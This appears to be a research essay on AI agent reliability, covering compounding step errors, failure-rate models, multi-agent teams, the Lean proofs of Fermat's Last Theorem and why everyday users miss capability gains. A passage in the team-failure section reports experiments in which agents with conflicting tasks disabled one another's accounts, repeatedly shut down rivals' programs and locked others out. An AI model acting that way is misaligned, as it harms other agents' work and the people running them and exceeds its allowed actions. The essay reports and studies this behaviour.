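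One remedy for a long, error-filled history is to remove it. Sinha and colleagues found that models lasted longer when they could see only the most recent turns, which works for a running sum because only the latest total matters. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this more strictly to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system made fresh calls to a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, and showed it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs. The model's error rate was roughly one in a thousand, so by the formula it would have had an even chance of lasting about 700 moves.

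The system asked for several answers to each step and accepted one when it was three votes ahead. It threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these were often wrong. It completed the puzzle without a single error. If the right answer competes with one wrong alternative and needs a lead of *k* votes, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* at 0.999 and *k* at 3, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in a billion. But the prompt already contained the strategy, and every move had one correct answer. Voting also works only if the model seldom repeats the same mistake, and Sinha and colleagues got little benefit from majority votes on the running sum. Even in the puzzle, some moves were harder for the model than others, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

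### Steps that affect one another

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the compounding formula as a baseline for comparison instead of as a description of agents. If an agent completes each of four separate repairs 80 per cent of the time, it should complete all four in one long task 41 per cent of the time, because it has more chances to fail. If it completes all four only 10 per cent of the time, something else is also causing failures. The steps in the long task may be harder, or the agent's earlier work may be getting in the way of its later work.

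In software maintenance, an agent's earlier work clearly does get in the way of its later work. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on chains of related bugs from real Python projects, usually three to a chain. Agents solved 58.9 per cent of bugs on average when they were given correct fixes for the earlier bugs, but 36.5 per cent when they had to build on their own earlier edits. In one chain, an agent fixing an early bug also rewrote three unrelated files. A later bug involved two of those files, and the agent failed all eight tests for it.

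The same results show that multiplying average success rates can underestimate how often agents complete a chain. At 36.5 per cent per bug, an agent would completely fix about 5 per cent of three-bug chains if the outcomes were independent. The agents fixed 17 per cent, close to the 20 per cent they managed with correct earlier code. Failures seem to have clustered. A bad edit spoiled several later attempts, while an agent that had got everything right so far was nearly as likely as usual to fix the next bug.

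A longer task can make even its opening steps harder. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, chains of small calculations in which each step used the previous result. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the same task continued to 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added just 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on tasks of 48 and 96 steps. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

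How fast accuracy declines also depends on what each step requires. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same range of Qwen3 models as Sinha and colleagues, but only had them add one to a counter. The models kept an accurate count, although they had failed to keep an accurate running sum in the Sinha study.

These are small models and artificial tasks, but the strongest recent models also get worse as steps accumulate. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test in which models write code for simulated 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The same model declined much less when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, so step accuracy depends on the harness as well as the model.

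### Do agents have a half-life?

Real tasks rarely divide into countable steps, but the chance of failure also compounds over time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its 50 per cent time horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing Monday's work, and the same chance of finishing Tuesday's, has a 25 per cent chance of finishing both. On this model, the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. The 99 per cent horizon is about a seventieth, so it would have to double roughly six times to reach the current 50 per cent horizon.

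A constant failure rate fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate implies that they would complete about 6 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 per cent. This could be because people recover better from mistakes, but, as Ord noted, it could also come from averaging over people of different ability.

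In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, discusses a new fit to METR's data that allows the failure rate to change during a task. In this fit the chance of success is

exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

where λ sets the timescale. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Every model had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6, while people's was about 0.37. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout a task, but *k* had hardly changed.

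Zhao shows that curves of this kind cannot establish whether the failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even when the rate is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. It succeeds on 36 per cent of four-hour tasks and 25 per cent of eight-hour ones. If a single constant failure rate applied to all tasks, its success rate would drop from 36 per cent to 13 per cent. The failure rate appears to fall because nearly all the successes at four hours come from the easier tasks.

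Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. When Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data, the evidence for a falling failure rate disappeared, and for some of the strongest models the rate seemed to rise. But this interpretation assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task. Zhao's own experiment with the 24-step and 48-step chains shows that this assumption can be false, so the question remains open.

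Whether the failure rate is constant matters most for work that has to be reliable. With a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99 per cent horizon of about 23 minutes, while a *k* of 0.6 implies less than a minute and a half. METR's type of curve gives different figures, and Ord calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

The value of *k* also affects how much of the recent progress a casual user could notice. Suppose an agent's horizon grows from one hour to 27 hours. With a constant failure rate, its failures on one-minute tasks fall from 1.1 per cent to 0.04 per cent, a change few people would notice. With a *k* of 0.6, they fall from 5.8 per cent to 0.8 per cent, and someone who asked for a dozen such tasks a day might well notice the difference within a few weeks.

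## What do teams of agents add, and how much of it is only more computation?

A single agent does one thing after another, and everything it reads and writes piles up in the same context. A team can do many things at once, and each agent's context holds only its own part of the work. Teams also use far more tokens, though, so when a team beats a single agent, the reason may be good organisation or simply more computation.

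### How a multi-agent run works

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial question about a merger. An orchestrator splits the question among three subagents that work at the same time. One looks at news and regulation, another reads official company filings, and the third works out the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings into an answer. A single agent facing the same sort of question searched the news, then the filings, and then followed one lead after another without looking broadly enough.

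Each subagent starts with a context that holds little besides its instructions. This helps because models tend to make more mistakes as a transcript fills up, especially with their own earlier errors. The drawback is that subagents see only the messages about one another's work, not the work itself, so they miss any findings the messages leave out.

With hundreds of agents, messages would overflow the orchestrator's context, so large teams keep a shared record outside it. This is often a task graph, a list of jobs that shows which ones must finish before others can start. An agent finds a job that is ready, marks it as taken so that no other agent duplicates it, and records the result. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by Clement Pang, describes one such system, Intent, which Pang has spent six months building. Models often stop before the whole job is complete,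 so Intent alerts them when finished tasks have made new ones possible. An agent that is running out of context can pass the information it has to a new agent and stop.

Finally, the team has to combine its agents' work. In programming, each agent usually edits its own copy of the code and then asks to merge its changes into the shared version (a pull request). Two agents may have changed the same lines in incompatible ways, and even changes that don't conflict may not work, so automatic tests or another agent check them first. Pang finds it useful to have reviewers that never saw the discussion behind a change, because they regularly spot an option the original agent missed.

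Adding agents saves time only on work that can happen in parallel. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, *n* agents need at least

*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*

of the time that one agent would need. With a tenth of the work in sequence, 1,000 agents finish at most 9.9 times faster than one, and 10,000 agents hardly improve on that.

### Many attempts at one task

The simplest kind of team doesn't divide the task at all. Every agent attempts the whole of it, and the team keeps the best result. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

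1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts, it has an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 64 per cent in 50 and 87 per cent in 100. Someone who tried the model once or twice would almost certainly conclude that it couldn't do the task, while a company that ran it 100 times would probably get a solution.

However, the company needs a way to recognise the solution. A hundred attempts produce, on average, two right answers and 98 wrong ones. If a checker accepts every right answer and one in a hundred wrong answers, it will accept about two right answers and one wrong one, so about two thirds of the answers it accepts are right. If it accepts one in ten wrong answers, only about a sixth are right. Running more attempts doesn't improve the share of accepted answers that are right.

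Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, measured how much this matters when agents answer hard questions by searching the web. They ran GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small open model, eight times on each of 155 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. A single attempt was right 25 per cent of the time. At least one of the eight attempts was right for 51 per cent of the questions, but choosing the most common answer often missed it and scored only 26 per cent. Adding an agent that searches the eight transcripts and compares their evidence raised the score to 37 per cent, about half of the possible gain. Such an agent typically added less than 6 per cent to the cost of the eight runs.

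The attempts were far from independent. Eight independent attempts, each with a 25 per cent chance of success, would include a right answer 90 per cent of the time, well above the observed 51 per cent. Presumably the model could answer some of the questions but not others, and repeated attempts do little for the second kind. The 87 per cent figure needs the same caution, because a model could also average 2 per cent by always solving two tasks in a hundred and never solving the other 98. A hundred attempts at each task would then still solve only two of them.

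### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A computer verifies every step, including those that a mathematician would skip as obvious. In 2026 Anthropic had teams of agents write two Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995, so the agents didn't have to discover a new argument. But they had to fill in everything that Wiles could take for granted, and people expected a Lean version to take years.

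The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the agents had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated work and lost track of which results depended on which. Anthropic then moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that one of its researchers, Tianyi Peng, had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent can split a hard statement into easier ones, and other agents can see which of them are ready to prove. Every statement has a plain-language description so that agents can find and reuse it. Statements and proofs are stored in separate files, which makes checking faster.

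With Prove2Me, dozens of agents finished the job in 11 days in August. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as much as Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, which they built on. In total, they produced about six billion output tokens. Peng occasionally told them what to prioritise, with instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon." Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day record of the run, says the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

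The record also shows the agents correcting one another's mistakes, which matters a lot when errors compound over 29,500 intermediate theorems. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's argument, and the second agent checked the objection, agreed and abandoned its planned route. The agents were worse at predicting their own progress. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, and they finished it that evening.

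*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the second proof, for which Anthropic ran 1,000 agents on an early version of Fable 5.2, with neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct them. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, because in earlier tests a single shared machine had run out of memory or processing power at about 100 agents. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. They submitted their proofs to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

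But the second team had a lot of help. Anthropic gave it the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first team had already proved, and a list of 60 statements to prove, made up of the theorem and 59 milestones toward it. Choosing the right milestones is a large part of planning a proof this long. The run, which Martin calls a "toy experiment", is good evidence that 1,000 agents can work together with general-purpose tools, but it doesn't show that they could have proved the theorem in 28.7 hours without this help.

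The larger number of agents also explains only part of the speed-up. The first run took eleven days, or about 264 hours, and the second was roughly nine times faster. The second run needed a third of the tokens and produced them about three times as fast. Replacing dozens of agents with 1,000 therefore only tripled the team's output per hour, at least as measured in tokens. The rest of the speed-up came from having less to write. The newer model and the supplied material may both have helped reduce the number of tokens needed.

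Even Lean can accept an invalid proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let a bogus short proof of the theorem pass as correct in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Anthropic had also put its first proof through two external checkers, which makes an undetected error of this kind much less likely. Most other work has no check nearly as reliable as Lean, even with this bug.

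The list price of Fable 5.2 is $40 per million output tokens, according to 凤凰网's *最强Fable 5.2震撼发布！费马大定理30小时形式化，全面碾压Opus 5.5* (2026). At that price, the second team's output of about two billion tokens would cost $80,000. The first team's six billion would cost $240,000, although it used an internal model without a list price. The full bill would be higher because customers also pay $8 per million tokens that a model reads, and agents read a lot. The output for a 500-token chat reply costs two cents, so the second team's output would cost as much as four million such replies.

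Neither proof shows that the task needed a team. Finding out would require giving a single agent the same budget and seeing how far it gets.

### Teams and single agents at equal budgets

Kim and colleagues made this comparison with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of small team, always with the same tools and instructions. In an "independent" team, the agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs. A "centralised" team had an orchestrator, the members of a "decentralised" team messaged each other directly, and a "hybrid" team had both an orchestrator and direct messages. The single agent got more rounds of work to make up for the lack of other agents.

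On average, the teams scored 0.3 per cent lower than the single agents, but the difference varied enormously between tasks. The table shows the single agents' mean success rate and how much better or worse the best and worst kinds of team did, relative to that rate.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
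| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The financial questions divide into parts, whereas in Minecraft, a building game, each move depends on the one before. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A centralised team put one agent on the recipe, another on checking an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third on the crafting. The first two used part of the budget and contributed nothing. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to worsen results once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of tasks.

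The final step in the independent teams joined the outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote, so a right answer could not replace a wrong one. Their poor results are therefore not evidence against making many attempts with a reliable check.

It is also unclear how closely the budgets were matched. The paper describes them as matched by rounds of work in one place and by tokens in another, but it also reports that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. If the budgets were matched only by rounds, the teams could use more tokens and still did no better on average. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and the teams had at most four agents. Most of the tasks were also far shorter than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, so a single agent rarely had more work than fit in its context.

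Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) also report, in *MAS-Orchestra*, that the gains from a team depend on the structure of the task, how testers verify results, and the ability of the orchestrator and its subagents. In their early experiments, a team often added little, even on difficult competition mathematics. They point out that a team's advantage can come from coordination and specialisation, or merely from the extra computation of several attempts. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of different sizes built applications. The tokens used per agent fell until a team had about eight members and then rose again, even though each agent had a smaller share of the work.

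Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares a team of 45 agents with agents working independently to find security holes in the same 15 open-source projects. The team's agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and chose where to search, while a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. The independent agents were assigned to particular parts of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 holes using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about ten holes per million tokens for the team and three for the independent agents.

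Anthropic had told the independent agents to search the core parts of each project, however, and about half of the team's discoveries were outside those parts. In the code that both groups searched, they used a similar number of tokens per hole found. The team's advantage therefore came largely from its freedom to choose where to look, which Anthropic could also have given the independent agents. But the two groups found only 12 of the same holes, so running both probably worked much better than running either one for longer would have. The team's members also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of fault. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated searching, although its token counts don't show this yet.

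### How teams go wrong

Searching for security holes suits a team because when one agent misses something, it doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also tried a project with many interlocking parts, a text-based fantasy game for the web. It ran teams of 10 to 80 agents for 12 hours each, on five models. All the games were bad, with unplayable speeds and baffling interfaces.

The share of changes that agents merged fell as the teams grew, most steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, agents on these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but completed few of them. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents gave up on them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because they rarely edited each other's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work.

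Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their copy of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked another group to cooperate and each make something impressive, more than half built either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another. This is a serious problem for repeated attempts, because a hundred agents that start with the same mistaken idea amount to fewer than a hundred independent attempts.

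The same tendency can bring down a system the agents share. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a computer with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the computer accepted 117 jobs.

Discussion doesn't reliably bring out what individual agents know. In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running the newest model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, worse than tossing a coin. Dividing the facts among separate contexts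 therefore made the groups less accurate, even though their members together had all the information they needed.

The most dramatic failures came when three agents had incompatible instructions to convert the same program into different programming languages, and none knew about the other two. The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs, disabling one another's accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended by force or did not end, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Anthropic set up this conflict on purpose, but based it on behaviour it had seen in real use. An orchestrator that hands out overlapping tasks could cause a similar conflict by accident.

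### The model, the harness or the spending

When a new model in a new harness with a very large budget does something impressive, it is hard to tell which to credit. In their survey of research on long-running agents, Chen and colleagues list dividing credit between model and harness among the field's most important open measurement problems. They also observe that the harness often limits what an agent can do, because the same model can complete longer tasks in a better one.

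The first Fermat proof seems to be an example. The agents failed until Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, and Anthropic credits the platform with the success. The agents produced the second proof without Prove2Me, which suggests that a better model can make up for a simpler harness. But Anthropic had also changed the number of agents, given each one its own machine, and supplied 60 statements and 47 lemmas. To separate these effects, Anthropic would have to run the old and new models in both harnesses from the same starting material. The four runs would cost several hundred thousand dollars at list price, which helps explain why clean comparisons are rare at this scale.

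The coordination experiments are cheaper, and they do keep the harness the same while changing the model. In the fantasy game, changing the model made a large difference to how the agents worked together, but it made little difference whether Anthropic assigned roles, appointed one agent as chief executive or told the agents to form teams. In the search for security holes, a team running Opus 4.8 found 41 and a team running Mythos Preview found 266. Unless the budgets were very unequal, the choice of model mattered more in that search than whether the agents cooperated.

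Kim and colleagues' data support the same conclusion for small teams. A simple statistical model based on little more than the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 per cent of the variation in results not used to fit it. A version with five times as many terms, most of them describing coordination, explained 37 per cent. Some of the apparent progress in teamwork is therefore progress in the AI models themselves, and better models also seem to be better at teamwork.

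A team can be worth having even if it gets no more out of each token than a single agent would, because it can finish much sooner. At 100 tokens per second, one agent would need about 230 days to write the two billion tokens that the second Fermat team wrote in just over a day. Few people would wait most of a year for one agent, and an agent that had to keep the whole project in its own context might never finish.

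Spending on this scale isn't always necessary either. In a smaller experiment, researchers at Anthropic used three personal Claude Max subscriptions, a plan anyone can buy, and had agents work together through Prove2Me. In three days they wrote a Lean proof of Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

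## Why do people who use AI every day not notice these gains?

Most people who use AI ask it for small things that it already does well. In March 2026 the polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults for Epoch AI, and about half had used an AI service in the past week. Of those users, 16 per cent had used one nearly every day, and 62 per cent had done no more than one or two quick tasks on their busiest day. Four in five had at some point used AI to look up information or get recommendations, 59 per cent to write or edit text, and 55 per cent to get advice or help with learning.

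People use AI for similar things at work. In the US Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), the most common use was searching for information or technical help, at 37 per cent, followed by writing and coming up with ideas, at 32 per cent each. Fewer people used AI for programming. Pew Research Center (2026) also found that Americans use chatbots mainly to look things up and get help with their jobs.

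Some ordinary use is technical, however. In the Ipsos survey, 37 per cent of users had tried AI for mathematics, data analysis, programming or similar work, the areas where Karpathy thinks models have improved most. But writing a spreadsheet formula also counts as technical work, and chatbots could usually do that two years ago.

### How many questions it takes to notice an improvement

Even someone who uses a chatbot every day can miss a large improvement. Suppose a model gets 1 per cent of a person's questions wrong and its successor gets 0.2 per cent wrong. By the compounding formula, the successor can finish tasks five times as long. To detect the difference reliably from single questions, the person would have to ask each model about

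*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

questions, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. With error rates of 0.01 and 0.002, *n* is about 1,460.

At ten questions a day, that takes nearly five months with each model. The old model would make about 15 mistakes in that time and the new one about three. Someone who asks two questions a day, three days a week, would need more than four and a half years with each model, and the company would have replaced both by then.

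The calculation also assumes that the person spots every mistake. If they spot only half, the error rates they see are 0.5 and 0.1 per cent, and they need about 2,900 questions per model.

People don't keep this sort of tally. They are more likely to remember one striking mistake, and the better model still makes some. Someone who asks it 300 questions has a 45 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong answer, and anyone who gets one can truthfully say that AI still makes things up.

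The argument applies only to questions that models already answer well. If errors fall from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, also a fivefold drop, the person needs fewer than 140 questions per model to tell the models apart, or about two weeks at ten a day. The difference appears even sooner on long tasks. If errors per step fall from 1 to 0.2 per cent, about a dozen attempts at a 200-step task with each model are usually enough.

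### Style, speed and answers that users cannot check

When two models are both nearly always right, people choose between them for other reasons. In *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?*, a developer describes going back from Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview to the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 for everyday questions, which probably wasn't as good but answered much faster. The developer used to rank models by asking niche questions about their own industry, but came to think this was a poor test.

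The same developer at first noticed no difference between Sonnet 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.5, even in programming. They realised only after using Opus for a while that it could work for an hour or more without going badly wrong, so they no longer had to keep interrupting it. This is one person's account, but the developer follows new models closely and was looking for improvements.

Arithmetic shows how little a gain in accuracy may matter when people vote on which of two chatbot replies is better. Suppose voters always pick the correct reply when only one is correct, and otherwise choose at random. If the old model's error rate is *e*₁ and the new model's is *e*₂, the new model wins a share of votes equal to

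1/2 + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/2

If votes depended only on accuracy, a new model with an error rate of 0.2 per cent would win about 50.4 per cent of votes against an old one with an error rate of 1 per cent. Chatbot rankings often convert such results to the Elo scale used in chess, on which this advantage is worth about three points. If the two models were equally accurate but voters slightly preferred the new one's style and chose it 55 per cent of the time, it would gain about 35 points. A modest change in tone or layout can therefore affect a model's rating about 12 times as much as removing four fifths of its errors.

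It would take about 120,000 votes to reliably distinguish a 50.4 per cent win rate from an even split. A popular ranking site can collect that many, but a single user cannot. Harder questions make votes more informative. If the old model gets 30 per cent wrong and the new one 10 per cent, the new one wins 60 per cent of votes, a lead of about 70 rating points.

All this assumes that voters can recognise a wrong answer. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and a confident mistake can look like a correct reply. If voters recognise only half of the mistakes, the advantage in the first example shrinks to 50.2 per cent, and if they recognise none, accuracy has no effect on the result.

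Experts can have the same problem with longer work. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes how Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, asked Claude Code to update a paper on voting by mail that he had published five years earlier. With little prompting, the agent gathered new data, ran the analyses and drafted a new paper. Hall then hired a graduate student to check everything by hand. The student found that the agent had done a lot right but had made several errors, including failing to collect all the data. Few users would pay for such a check, and without one they might overrate the agent.

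In a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, respondents used 66 per cent of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits (Epoch AI, *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI*, 2026). Epoch warns that the amount of editing is not a direct measure of quality. The outputs may have been good, or people may not have looked closely.

### Plans, prices and default settings

Few people have access to a paid AI plan. In the Ipsos survey, 7 per cent of adults had one for ChatGPT, 6 per cent for Gemini and 2 per cent for Claude, including plans paid for by an employer or school. Paid plans for Microsoft Copilot were the most common, at 15 per cent, and two thirds of those came through an employer or school. Even among people who used AI for work, half had their own subscription or none.

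Many people also come across AI inside other products, where they usually can't choose the model. Nearly half of the Gemini users in the survey had seen an AI answer at the top of their Google search results, more than had opened Gemini to ask a question. Most Meta AI users had used it within apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram. People whose idea of AI comes from these search answers know little about what the same company's best model can do.

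People don't always know when they are using a weaker model, either. Eighteen per cent of users said a service switched them to a less capable or slower version at least once a month. Another 25 per cent weren't sure whether this had happened.

Long runs are also expensive. Rebuilding gotree with Opus 4.7 cost $251, more than a year of ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month, and the list price of the thousand-agent Fermat proof was at least $80,000. In July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on a project across a person's apps and files. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), it went first to the Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans and reached Plus and Business within days. OpenAI charges for it by usage, and administrators at companies and universities can limit their staff's spending.

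Price is probably not the main barrier to trying an agent, though. Early in 2026 OpenAI opened Codex, its coding agent, to people on its free plan and its cheap Go plan. A free plan may not cover a day-long job, but it lets people see an agent at work. Yet *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found, using OpenAI's data from June, that fewer than 1 per cent of OpenAI's individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days.

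Many people may not know that there are AI agents to try. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans to name the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 per cent mentioned chatbots and almost nobody mentioned agents.

### Safeguards that switch models

Some people choose the strongest model but get a weaker one for certain requests. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has much the same abilities as Mythos but adds safeguards against dangerous uses such as hacking. When these block a request, Anthropic sends it to the older, weaker Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Anthropic tightened the safeguards before restoring access to Fable 5 in July, and acknowledged that they would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The switch is therefore especially likely to affect the ordinary work of programmers, who are more likely than most users to notice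 a better model.

At first, one of the safeguards was hidden. According to Fortune (2026), people who used Fable 5 to help build their own AI models could get a less capable model without being told. A researcher who got the weaker model could easily have decided that Fable 5 was no great improvement. After complaints, Anthropic said it would make the switch visible.

As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for some requests that its safeguards block before the model writes anything, including those it suspects involve dangerous biology or the development of advanced AI models. Customers who have turned on automatic switching pay the Opus rate for the replacement answer.

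The general public could not use Fable 5 for part of June. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, recalls having it for three days before US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw it until 1 July. Anyone who first tried Claude in the second half of June was using an older model.

Safeguards do little to explain why most people miss the gains, since a request for a recipe or a cover letter rarely triggers them. They mainly affect programmers, biologists and security researchers. These groups are fairly small, but other people may rely on their opinions of new models.

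### Who runs agents

Estimates of how many people use agents depend heavily on the definition. *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026), a survey by the consultancy EY, found that 16 per cent of people across 23 markets had, in the past six months, used AI that acts on their behalf. That description could cover much simpler tools than a coding agent. Ipsos asked American AI users whether they had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously, and 9 per cent said yes. Johnston and colleagues could see who had opened Codex, so they didn't have to rely on people's own descriptions.

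| Group | What counts as using an agent | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 23 markets | AI that acted on their behalf in the past six months | 16% | EY |
| Americans who had used AI in the past week, March 2026 | Ever used a system that completes tasks autonomously | 9% | Ipsos |
| OpenAI's organisational users, June 2026 | Used Codex in the past 28 days | 17.3% | Johnston and colleagues |
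| OpenAI's individual users, June 2026 | Used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | Johnston and colleagues |

These figures are probably out of date, because agents are spreading quickly. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the number of weekly Codex users at more than five million in early June, about a fifth of them office workers and others who don't write software for a living. By late July, OpenAI counted ten million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work together, or about one for every 80 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the start of the year. The Next Web points out that the ten million figure is OpenAI's own count and doesn't show how many of these people pay or will keep using the products. Karpathy's guess in October that some 20 million people do complex work with the best public models would fit continued growth.

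The few people who use agents use them a lot. Codex produced 16.5 per cent of the text that OpenAI's models generated for individual users, though fewer than one in a hundred of those users had opened it. The average Codex user must therefore have generated at least 20 times as much text as the average person who used only ChatGPT.

Even so, most agent users don't leave agents to work for days or run them in teams. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and found that a typical session had about four prompts, each setting off around ten actions. In the week that Johnston and colleagues examined, about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once.

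In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of individual Codex users made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6 per cent did. Johnston and colleagues had an AI model estimate these times from the requests, and the figures don't measure how often Codex succeeded. Since fewer than 1 per cent of individual users had opened Codex at all, fewer than about one in 400 seem to have given it a job that long.

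### OpenAI's "capability overhang"

OpenAI calls the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them a capability overhang. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) estimates this gap using reasoning tokens, which a model writes before it answers. It compares ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all have the same access to reasoning models.

A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. These heavy users used almost three times as many per message, so the rest of the difference came mostly from sending more messages. OpenAI staff used 15 times as many on average as the median Plus user, even with Codex excluded. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly, 14 per cent had never used reasoning and 19 per cent had never used data analysis.

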